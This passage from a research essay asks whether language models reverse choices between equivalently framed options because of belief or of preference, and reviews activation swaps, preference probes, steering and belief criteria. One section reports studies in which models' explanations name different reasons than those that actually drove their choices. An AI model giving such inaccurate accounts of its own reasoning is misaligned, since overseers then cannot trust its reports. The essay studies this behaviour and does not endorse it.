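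Overlap can also rise just because accuracy rises. If *a* and *b* are the two accuracies and *J* is the overlap, the share of questions the model gets right under both prompts is (*a* + *b*) × *J*/(1 + *J*). The share that Qwen got right under only one prompt on MMLU-17 therefore fell from 18.3 to 17.6 percent, a drop of about 34 questions. For GLM, that share fell further, from 21.1 to 17.3 percent.

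Gao and colleagues ran several controls. Adding the STATE token without swapping anything changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points when they scored the option letters directly. They also compared the text of each altered answer with the original on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The median was 0.88 for the swap, 0.66 when they replaced the state with zeros, and 0.62 when they replaced it with randomly drawn STATE activations. Swapping the last ordinary token instead of STATE hardly changed the answers (0.98). When they put STATE before the answer options, over 95 percent of the answers were unusable.

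So the effect depends on what the donor state contains and where it is inserted. But the controls don't show that it depends on the framing, because none of them used a donor state from a reworded prompt with the same framing. Gao and colleagues had two wordings of each instruction, so swapping states between those would have measured the effect of rewording alone.

### Whether the swapped state carries the answer

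The STATE token comes after the question and all the options, so the model may have already computed an answer by then. Swapping the internal representation at that token could copy that answer from one prompt to the other without changing how the model represents the question.

Both accuracies rose in every row of the table. If the swap only copied answers, the two prompts would trade accuracies and the overlap would stay the same, though the swap could still be copying some answers. One possible reason for the rise is that a swapped run combines information from both prompts, much as a vote would. On MedQA-CH, Qwen scored 80.26 percent when asked for the correct options with swapped states, and an ordinary vote over both kinds of prompt scored 80.20 percent. Gao and colleagues point out that a vote over both kinds of swapped run scored higher, at 81.56 percent, but that is a difference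 of only about 14 questions.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a hidden state at the end of a prompt can encode a model's choice. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B to choose which of two tasks to do. They took pairs of prompts that listed the same tasks in opposite orders and swapped the hidden states at the token that closes the user's message. This flipped the choice in 56.9 percent of 9,611 cases. In a smaller set of prompts where the swap flipped about 84 percent of choices, it still flipped about 31 percent after they replaced both tasks in the prompt receiving the state with unrelated ones. The state therefore seems to have partly encoded which position to pick, regardless of the task listed there.

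StateSwap also studies a different kind of framing. Its two prompts describe every option in the same words and differ only in whether the task is to find correct options or wrong ones. The results suggest that the instruction changes the hidden state in a way that affects the answer. They don't show whether a model recognizes one option under two descriptions.

### Exchanging the descriptions of one option

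Researchers could test that by swapping states at the tokens of the gain and loss descriptions. In the disease problem, the recipient prompt might describe the sure programme as "exactly 400 of the 600 people will die", and the donor prompt as "exactly 200 of the 600 people will be saved". Everything else, including the description of the gamble, should be the same in both prompts.

The prompt should describe the sure programme before the gamble. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the states for the sure programme can't contain a choice between it and a gamble that hasn't appeared yet. They could still contain an evaluation of the sure programme, such as a judgement that it sounds bad.

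A swap close to the answer would be much harder to interpret, because it might transfer only a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that just after a model read the last option, probes could identify the list position of the option it favoured. The letter it would output became readable only later, near the answer.

Wong and colleagues also substituted states at the line break after an option. When they moved the options' contents to different letters, they could match line breaks by content or by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B, matching by content restored 70 percent of the lost score for the original answer, and matching by letter restored 18 percent. In Qwen3-8B, matching by content restored 71 percent and matching by letter restored 91 percent. Models seem to differ in how they store information about options, so researchers would have to find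 suitable tokens and layers for each model.

A line break is a convenient place to swap representations because the two descriptions may have different numbers of tokens. However, if researchers change only the representation at the line break, later tokens can still draw on the original words. Swapping every token of the description avoids this, but doing so at the first layer amounts to rewriting the prompt. Researchers should therefore repeat the swap starting from different layers. This would also be a better test of whether framing takes effect in the late layers, as Hwang and colleagues concluded from the logit lens.

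Three donors would help separate the outcome from the wording. The recipient below always reads that 400 of the 600 people will die.

| Donor description | What differs from the recipient | Expected effect if only the number of survivors matters | Expected effect if only the wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 600 will be saved | Wording | No change | More sure choices |
| 200 of 600 will die | Number of survivors | More sure choices | No change |
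| 400 of 600 will be saved | Both | More sure choices | More sure choices |

If the first donor leaves the choice unchanged, that means little by itself, because the model may not use those tokens at those layers. The second donor tests whether it does. If swapping in "200 of 600 will die" changes the choice and swapping in "200 of 600 will be saved" doesn't, the model is using the state but treating the two descriptions of the same outcome alike. That would be good evidence that it recognizes their equivalence when computing its choice, at least at those tokens and layers. If the model still reversed its choice between the two wordings in ordinary runs, the wording would have to be affecting the choice through other tokens or layers.

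Researchers should measure choice probabilities, not just the leading answer. Suppose the model picks the sure programme in 30 percent of recipient runs, 80 percent of donor runs and 55 percent of runs with the swap. The swap has closed (55 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 50 percent of the gap. If swapping in a paraphrase with the same framing raises the probability only to 33 percent, most of the 25-point increase is due to the change of framing.

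A changed choice would show that the difference between the two states can affect the decision, but not what that difference is. The loss description might lead the model to represent fewer survivors, or to represent the same 200 survivors less favourably. It might only make a particular word more likely in the answer.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) uses a design that could help narrow this down. The recipient has to do something different with the donor's intermediate result, so the correct output differs from the donor's. For example, the donor prompt could offer 200 certain survivors against a gamble that saves 100 people on average, and the recipient prompt could offer 300 certain survivors against a gamble that saves 250 on average. Suppose the model chooses the option with more survivors on average, and so takes the sure programme in both. If the swap transfers the number 200,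 the recipient should now compare 200 with 250 and take the gamble, even though the donor didn't. In the paper's experiment, on spatial reasoning, the swaps changed outputs but didn't provide the predicted evidence that the intermediate state had transferred.

Substitution can also put a model into a condition that no real prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that such interventions often do this. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that a substitution can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway. This might happen when a model has read "die" and then receives a state from "saved". Its choice would then show a way it can use the state, but it may not use it that way in ordinary runs.

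### Measuring what a model favours

Substitution replaces a hidden state as a whole. To find out whether a framing changes how much a model values an option, researchers need to identify the part of the state that represents value. Gilg and colleagues looked for an evaluative representation, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

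They first measured preferences over 6,000 tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. The model saw two tasks at a time, in random order, and chose one to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task with a Thurstonian model, in which the value of task *i* varies from one choice to the next around a mean *μ*ᵢ with standard deviation *σ*ᵢ. The probability of choosing task *i* over task *j* is then

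Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ)/√(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have mean utilities of 1.2 and 0.2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92 percent of the time.

Next, they showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict its utility from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On tasks they hadn't used for training, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics they had left out of training, it was 0.834 and 0.872.

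A probe could predict a model's choices by recognising the kind of task. If a model nearly always prefers fiction to harmful requests, for example, detecting the topic is enough to predict those choices well. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a baseline probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors describing its content. The probes trained on the models' own hidden states predicted choices better than this baseline, especially on new topics.

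They also changed what the model preferred while keeping the task the same. In one test, they edited a single sentence in the ten-sentence biography of the character the model was playing, so that the character loved or hated a subject. The task on that subject had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

In another test, Gemma played either its usual assistant or an evil character, and the probe scored its hidden states on prefilled responses to harmful and benign requests. The average score was 4.52 lower for harmful requests than for benign ones when Gemma played the assistant, but 1.15 higher when it played the evil character. The text-encoder baseline gave harmful requests lower scores in both cases. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the content of the text, though Qwen didn't show the same reversal.

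### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of it to Gemma's layer 23 hidden states for one task's tokens and subtracted the same multiple for the other task's tokens. They tested both task orders. As the strength went from −6 to +6 percent of the hidden states' average norm, the probability that Gemma chose the first of these tasks, whichever order they appeared in, rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

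This shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma normally relies on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the hidden states, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The model may spread its evaluation over several directions, so a framing reversal that persists without this one could still come from how the model values the options.

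Steering did not work on Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, switching from negative to positive steering raised the chance of choosing the steered task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't produce a clear effect either. For Qwen, then, there is evidence that the vector predicts preferences but not that it causes choices.

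Results from steering with a framing vector can be hard to interpret too. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) found that adding the difference loss-framed requests made to internal representations sometimes moved a trading agent's choices in the opposite direction from the requests themselves. The requests differed in content as well as framing.

### Comparing value across framings

No one seems to have used the preference vector on gain and loss descriptions of the same option, but the method would be simple. Researchers would run the model on each description separately and compare the probe's scores. They would also need scores for ordinary paraphrases and for options with different outcomes to judge whether the difference between framings is large.

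When a model reverses its choice between two programmes, the relevant quantity is the sure programme's score minus the gamble's. A drop in one score isn't enough to explain the reversal, because loss wording might make everything sound worse, which would lower both scores and leave the ranking unchanged.

| Description | Sure programme | Gamble | Sure minus gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
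| Loss wording that lowers both scores equally | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss wording that lowers the sure programme more | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the last row predicts a reversal, in which the model assigns the sure programme a higher value than the gamble under gain wording and a lower value under loss wording.

The existing probe may not be suitable, because Gilg and colleagues trained it on tasks for the model to do, not on outcomes for other people. Researchers could train a new probe on choices between outcomes, but they should leave out the framing pairs. If the training data includes the model's reversed choices, the probe can learn to score gain and loss descriptions differently just to match those choices, and its scores would then add no new evidence.

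They should also fit a text-encoder baseline to the same data. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that surface wording accounted for a substantial part of what its probes detected. Gain and loss descriptions always differ in wording, so a probe could separate them without detecting any difference in value.

### Truth and preference in the same vector

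The main obstacle is that the preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested it on 500 of each, using only facts the models had learned. The average scores of true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91 percent of the time for Gemma and 82 percent for Qwen.

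*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one direction in a model's hidden states reflected both value judgements and factual truth. It calls this direction the Valence-Assent Axis.

This might still be a kind of preference. Some of Gilg and colleagues' prompts asked the model to say the statement, and an assistant trained to be honest may favour saying true things. When they told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones. But in a related test, an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's scores, so such reversals are weak evidence about what the model values.

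A score could mix belief with preference, which researchers studying framing want to separate. Suppose "400 people will die" scores lower than "200 people will be saved". The model might value the outcome less under the first description. Or it might value the outcome equally under both descriptions but be less confident that the first is true, perhaps because it hasn't inferred that the two are equivalent.

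Researchers could check this by scoring true and false statements about both good and bad outcomes. If a programme leaves exactly 200 of 600 people alive, "more than 100 people will live" is true and "more than 500 people will live" is false, though the false statement describes a better outcome. With many such statements, researchers could estimate how much truth raises the score when the outcomes are equally good. If truth alone raises it by 0.5, a difference of 0.4 between framings could easily come from belief.

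### A preference readout that fell from 95 to 65 percent

A probe's accuracy can also come from flaws in how researchers test it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same paper. The task was to tell from a model's hidden states which of two replies a person, not the model, had preferred. The first version reported that a small network got 95.2 percent of pairs right, but the corrected figure is 64.7 percent. Always picking the longer reply gets 52.9 percent.

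The evaluator scores each pair of replies and picks the first reply if the score is positive. The original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin put it second, accuracy fell to 19.2 percent, because in about three quarters of pairs the evaluator picked whichever reply came first. Kirin then scored every pair in both orders and split the score into a content part and a position part, much as Huang separated stance from bias. For example, if the score is 1.5 with the preferred reply first and 1.0 with it second, the evaluator picks the first reply both times. The content part is half the difference between the scores, 0.25, which slightly favours the preferred reply, and the remaining 1.25 is position bias.

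A linear probe in the first version had a different problem, and its accuracy later fell from 84.5 to 61.5 percent. Kirin trained it on the difference between the two replies' hidden states and included each pair in both orders. For some pairs, one order was in the training data and the other was in the test data. Reversing the order only flips the signs of the difference, so a probe that had learned one order would automatically get the other right.

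Gilg and colleagues seem to have avoided both mistakes, since they randomised the task order, scored each task separately and tested their probe on new tasks. But both would be easy to make with framing pairs. If an option's gain description is in the training data and its loss description is in the test data, a probe can do well by recognising the scenario. Researchers should therefore keep all descriptions of an option on the same side of the train-test split, and score any comparison of two descriptions in both orders.

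## When the evidence points to belief and when to preference

A model may reverse its choice when the framing changes because of what it believes about the options or because of how it values them. Both causes can produce the same choices, so researchers also need evidence about what the model represents and what changes its answer.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose a model picks the sure programme in the disease problem 98 percent of the time under gain wording and 28 percent under loss wording. These are Qwen3 235B's rates when Chandramouli and Gernand's four problems are pooled. The log-odds of a choice with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 3.9 for 98 percent and −0.9 for 28 percent, so the wording moves the log-odds by about 4.8.

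A logistic choice rule connects these figures to values:

log-odds of the sure programme = *k* × (value of the sure programme − value of the gamble),

where *k* is how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a rule of this form is exact for a model that answers with a single token. Sampling from the model's scores is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each score and taking the highest total, which is a standard economic model of choice. At temperature 1, the log-odds of "A" over "B" are simply A's score minus B's. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities, but a score could be high because the model values the outcome, because it thinks the outcome is likely, or because it favours the letter.

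As in the earlier examples, let *n* survivors be worth √*n*. The sure programme is then worth 14.1 and the gamble 8.2, and a *k* of 0.65 gives the 98 percent. If the gamble's value stays the same, the sure programme's value has to fall to 6.7 to give 28 percent under loss wording. Either a change in belief or a change in value can produce this fall.

| What the loss wording changes | Probability that 200 people live | Value of 200 people living | Value of the sure programme | Predicted share of sure choices |
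|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.475 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 28% |
| Value | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28% |

Both fits are exact because the choice depends only on the product of probability and value. Offering a different alternative wouldn't distinguish between them. If it were worth 5, both would predict that the model picks the sure programme 75 percent of the time.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point about medical decisions, where different values can explain the same choice if the probabilities also differ. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* adds that if values may depend on anything the model reads, they can explain any set of choices without beliefs, because one can always say that the model values whatever it did in response to that text. The paper therefore lets values depend only on the action and the true state of the world, and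 counts any other useful information in the choices as belief. This restriction is reasonable for studying diagnoses, but it would rule out the preference explanation of a framing reversal from the start.

### Measuring the belief separately

One approach is to have the model report its belief when it chooses. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. Each model first estimated the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the facts alone. In a new conversation, it read the same facts and how bad each mistake would be, then reported a probability and a decision together.

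If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1 percent. Suppose it estimates 20 percent from the facts but withholds support after reading the costs. If its estimate is now 5 percent, its stated belief has changed, but if the estimate is still 20 percent, the model has misapplied the costs.

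Both errors were common. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than sampling noise would produce. The noise has to be subtracted because the researchers compared one report with an average of five. If single reports have a standard deviation of 0.10, a model whose belief hasn't changed would still show an average difference of about 0.09.

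Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original estimates and apply the costs correctly. For models trained to answer directly, unfamiliar framings increased the belief shift by at most 0.02, but 16 to 43 percent of decisions were still wrong when the whole type of payoff was new. Unfamiliar topics doubled or tripled the belief shift but hardly affected the decisions. So in these models, a new framing mostly disrupted the step from belief to action.

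The result doesn't transfer directly to description invariance. The framings described different situations, such as buying insurance or placing a bet, that shared the same probability threshold. The experimenters also supplied the values, so a wrong decision might reflect a calculation error rather than a preference.

The method could still separate the two fits above. After the model chooses under loss wording, researchers could ask how many people it expects to survive. The belief fit predicts an average of 0.475 × 200 = 95, and the value fit predicts 200. An answer near 95 would be strong evidence for the belief explanation. An answer of 200 would be weaker evidence against it, since the model may do the subtraction only when someone asks.

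### What favours each diagnosis

The case for belief is strongest when the model doesn't represent the options' equivalence in a usable form while choosing, and telling the model about it removes the reversal. The stated-equivalence condition tests the second point, and its controls show whether the model is merely complying with a hint.

To attribute a framing effect to preference, researchers need evidence that the model passes the equivalence check, represents the same consequences under both wordings, and bases its choice partly on those consequences. If it still ranks the sure programme above the gamble under only one wording, the best remaining explanation is that it values the options differently depending on the wording. A readout such as the preference vector could support this explanation, provided it isn't measuring confidence instead.

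Response-form bias can look like either pattern. Chandramouli and Gernand randomised whether the sure option was A or B, so a fixed preference for a letter can't have produced Qwen3's gap. But when Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments, changing an option's position could change the value inferred for it. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences varied, which mattered most when two options were nearly tied. So a small reversal between close options is much weaker evidence about belief or preference than a shift of 4.8 in the log-odds.

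The wording may also lead the model to infer something unstated, such as that the programme has a poor record or that the speaker opposes it. The model's beliefs then differ between framings, even though it recognises the stated outcomes as the same.

| Explanation | Equivalence check | While choosing | After the model learns of the equivalence | Test that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence not recognised | Fails, or passes without using the answer later | Survivors missing, wrong or unused | Reversal disappears | State the equivalence just before the choice |
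| Different values | Passes | Same survivors, used under both wordings | Reversal usually remains | Compare the value of both options under each wording |
| Response-form bias | May pass or fail, depending on the format | Same survivors and same values | Reversal usually remains | Change the labels, order and answer format |
| Inference from the wording | Passes for the stated outcomes | Same survivors, different beliefs about something unstated | Reversal may remain | Say that a coin toss decided the wording |

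### A mixed case

A single reversal can have several causes. Suppose researchers start with the 98 and 28 percent above and add changes to the prompt one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The later figures are all invented.

| Prompt | Sure choices, gain wording | Sure choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording only | 98% | 28% | 70 | 4.8 |
| Adds the other wording and a question about which is longer | 98% | 40% | 58 | 4.3 |
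| States that both describe one option | 98% | 73% | 25 | 2.9 |
| Says that a coin toss decided the wording | 98% | 81% | 17 | 2.4 |
| Asks for an answer in the model's own words | 98% | 86% | 12 | 2.1 |

The reversal shrinks most when the prompt states the equivalence, so part of it probably came from the model not recognising the equivalence or not using it. The drop from only showing the other wording is harder to classify, because that wording could have helped the model recognise the equivalence or prompted it to consider a different value. The coin toss and the change of format reduce the reversal less, which suggests that the model also drew an inference from the wording and had some response-form bias.

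That leaves a gap of 12 percentage points. Suppose the model also gives 200 as the number of survivors in nearly every run, changes its choice when researchers alter that number in its hidden states, and values the sure programme less under loss wording. Preference would then be the best explanation for the remaining gap, although the other causes together explain most of the original gap in percentage points.

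How much of the gap remains depends on the scale. It is 12/70, or 17 percent, in percentage points, but 2.1/4.8, or about 43 percent, in log-odds. A researcher using percentage points would therefore attribute less of this reversal to preference. If the model believes the statement of equivalence only after reading about the coin toss, the order in which the two are added would also change how much each step seems to explain.

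Log-odds are also hard to measure by sampling when the probability is near 0 or 100 percent. With 120 runs, the standard error of the log-odds at 98 percent is 1/√(120 × 0.98 × 0.02), or about 0.65, which is larger than some of the changes in the table. For open models, researchers can avoid this sampling error by reading the scores of the answer tokens directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. This method works for the prompts that require a single letter but not for free-text answers.

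### When an internal state counts as a belief

The diagnoses depend on finding an internal state that represents the equivalence, but a state can carry that information without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for belief. A state can meet each criterion to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call the state a belief.

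| Criterion | Requirement | Test for the belief that two options are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It separates equivalent pairs from near misses |
| Coherence | It follows logical relations and survives rewording | It gives the same result when the pair is reversed, and the opposite result for "these are different options" |
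| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | A probe trained on disease problems also works on money and forests |
| Use | The model uses it in the way one would expect of a belief | Altering it changes answers that depend on whether the options are the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of these is enough on its own. For example, the truth probes that failed on negated statements had scored over 80 percent on common facts without negations. A probe for equivalent options could do well just by detecting that the two numbers add up to 600. Checking for coherence wouldn't rule this out, because the sum stays the same when the pair is reversed.

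The criterion of use needs particular care here, because an agent can believe that two descriptions fit the same option and still rank them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. The corresponding test for framing would strengthen the representation of "these are the same option" and check whether the preference reversal stops. But Agamemnon already knows that his two descriptions fit one act, and strengthening that belief wouldn't change his ranking, so the test would wrongly indicate that he lacks it.

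A better test would use a question whose answer depends on the equivalence but not on how the model values the outcome. For example, the prompt could describe three programmes, two of them the same programme in different words, say that each distinct programme costs $1 million, and ask for the total cost. A model that represents the two descriptions as the same programme should answer $2 million. If altering the internal state changes the answer to $3 million, the model uses that state as a belief, whether or not its choices also change.

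When the prompt contains only one description, the model may have no state that represents "the same option." The relevant belief is then about the outcome, such as that 200 people will live. The criteria still apply, and coherence now requires the state representing this belief to be similar whether the outcome is described as a gain or a loss.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to representations of truth and found strong accuracy in large models. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, and training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, the criterion that covers rewording, was only moderate. So a model can have something that resembles belief in general but not have it reliably when one option is described in two ways.

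Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add the requirement that a state counts as a belief only if being false would make it defective. Imagination doesn't meet this requirement, because there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text don't meet it either, because a false representation isn't defective if it improves the predictions, but that further training that rewards truthful answers can turn these states into beliefs.

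People also choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so a model that only predicts text could reverse its choice because it correctly predicts what a person would pick. The reversal would be evidence of neither a confused belief nor a preference of the model's own. Researchers could test for this by asking the model to predict people's choices in one conversation and to choose for itself in another. If the answers match closely, imitation is a serious possibility.

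### Whether the inconsistency is genuine

Inconsistent answers don't always come from inconsistent beliefs, even in people. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, give three criteria for showing that someone holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time:

- one person gives the inconsistent answers, with no chance to learn anything new in between;
- the answers plausibly reflect beliefs and not guesses;
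- the person acknowledges the inconsistency, which helps rule out a misread question.

In their second experiment, 274 people answered sets of three questions. Some sets tested knowledge that people might not connect, such as whether whales have hair, whether they are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Other sets were ambiguous. For example, someone might say that all ducks lay eggs but that male ducks don't, because they took the first question to be about species of duck. People then saw their answers together and could revise them.

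About 22 percent of people were inconsistent on the knowledge questions and 38 percent on the ambiguous ones. Sommer and Lombrozo asked the inconsistent people what had gone wrong. Of those who were inconsistent on the knowledge questions, 42 percent blamed their own answers, compared with 8 percent of those who were inconsistent on the ambiguous ones. Eight percent of all participants met every criterion, meaning that they gave inconsistent answers to the knowledge questions, wanted to revise them, and blamed the answers.

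A framing test with a language model can meet the learning criterion because each conversation starts from the same weights. But if Chalmers is right that separate conversations involve separate entities, no single entity has given both answers. Repeated sampling helps rule out guesses, since a model that chooses an option 98 percent of the time has a clear tendency, while one that chooses it 52 percent of the time may not.

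For the remaining criterion, researchers could show the model both of its choices and ask whether one was wrong, whether it had read the descriptions differently, or whether it stands by both. Standing by both while agreeing that the outcomes are the same would fit a difference in values. But a model might admit a mistake just because the question suggests one, so the test should also include ambiguous pairs, like the question about ducks, and pairs of choices that are consistent. If the model admits mistakes as often for these pairs as for the original ones, its admissions are weak evidence that it made a mistake.

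### What a model says mattered and what moved its choice

A model's explanation of its choice can be wrong even when the choice is systematic. Freedman and Toni tested this by describing two options with four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, each rated low, medium or high. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β*ᵢ* *dᵢ*,

where *dᵢ* is A's advantage on attribute *i* and β*ᵢ* is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, and the rest is equal, the contributions are +1.2 and −1.6. With β₀ at zero, the log-odds are −0.4, so the model should choose B about 60 percent of the time, and safety contributes most to that choice.

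The regressions predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the model and the regression named the same attribute as most important only 61.0 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties. The two disagreed 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, compared with 11 percent in the quarter where those attributes were furthest apart.

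Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute from the descriptions in 314 cases of disagreement. The choice changed in 59.2 percent of cases when they removed the attribute the regression had picked, and in 36.0 percent when they removed the one the model had named. The comparison favours the regression somewhat, because it always picked an attribute that supported the model's actual choice. Still, this is good evidence that a model's choices can reveal priorities that it misreports in its explanations.

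Researchers could measure the effect of framing by adding the wording to the regression as another attribute. If 100 extra survivors raised the log-odds of choosing the sure programme by 3 and loss wording lowered them by 4.8, the wording would have the same effect as 160 fewer survivors.

The regression couldn't show why the wording had this effect, though, because its weight would combine any changes in belief and value. Freedman and Toni call the patterns they found "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns of behaviour. But a tendency to give safety more weight than efficacy resembles a preference at least as much as a belief. Their method is better at showing what influenced a choice than whether the influence came through belief or desire.

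### Whether there is any fact to find

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well. On this view, an interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together. If one interpreter concludes that the model doubts that 200 people will live, another concludes that it values their survival less, and both interpretations explain its behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

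The best reply is to accept this view of belief but consider more of the model's behaviour. The two fits at the start of this section agree on every choice between programmes but make different predictions elsewhere. Suppose the model values money in proportion to the amount and can buy a bet that pays $100 if 200 people live. Under loss wording, the belief fit predicts that it will pay up to $47.50, and the value fit predicts up to $100. The fits also differ on how many survivors the model will estimate and how it will respond when it learns that the two wordings are equivalent.

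An interpreter could defend either fit by adding assumptions, such as that loss wording also changes how much the model values money. But each added assumption makes the explanation worse, and by interpretationism's own standard, we should prefer the better explanation.

Researchers can also test reported beliefs without assuming what the model wants. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* does this with medical diagnoses. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for many patients, but more often recommends treatment for the ones who turn out to have it. If the model's values don't depend on the text it reads, it must be choosing with information that its reports leave out. The paper found such discrepancies in the models it tested, though they were small for the strongest ones. The test supports the reply only if researchers can justify that assumption about values for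 framed options.

The objection may still be right for some models. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, and a model might use one internal state to represent both how likely an outcome is and how good it is. If every estimate, bet and intervention fitted both accounts equally well, researchers should report that the evidence doesn't favour either one.

### Recognition that is stored but unavailable

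The other objection is that a model may store the fact that two options are equivalent but be unable to use it when choosing, as theories of fragmented belief allow. The model would then pass an equivalence check and still reverse its choice when the wording changed, just as it would if the wording changed its values.

This happens with people's knowledge. In Sommer and Lombrozo's first experiment, each person answered one of four sets of three questions, such as the set about whales. Across the four sets, 20.5 percent of people were inconsistent when the question that depended on the other two came first, compared with 8 percent when it came last. Sommer and Lombrozo suggest that people make their beliefs consistent only when they can access them together. They don't think the inconsistency requires separate fragments, because the three questions in a set are about the same topic.

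Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found something similar in language models playing games with hidden information, such as a simple form of poker. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the model acted. In four of five tests, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the model did when asked. Yet in about 95 percent of games, the model would have got a better payoff by choosing the best action given the probe's output. Steering the hidden states towards particular beliefs also only weakly affected its actions. Information can therefore be present in a model just before it makes a choice and hardly affect that choice.

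To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. For some targets, such as the opponent's type, it did little better than chance, so the model must have computed part of the answer. This control wouldn't help in the disease problem, because a linear predictor given 600 and 400 can learn to subtract them.

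Evidence that a model represents the two options as equivalent supports a preference explanation only if the model uses that equivalence in the choice under study. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal representation of the number of survivors under each wording. If raising the number from 200 to 300 adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the sure programme under both wordings, the model is using the number in both cases, and a lack of access to it is a poor explanation for the gap between the model's choices. If the change adds 1 under gain wording and nothing under loss wording, the model may represent the number but fail to use it when the description mentions deaths.

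A model may store the fact that two framings describe the same option but not use it when choosing. This belongs with the belief explanations, because the model never applies its values to that fact. If this is the cause, a reminder just before the choice should remove the reversal without changing what the model values. If neither the intervention nor the reminder has an effect, the cause remains unclear. The researchers may have altered the wrong layer or token, or the model may have failed to use the reminder, just as it failed to use the stored fact.
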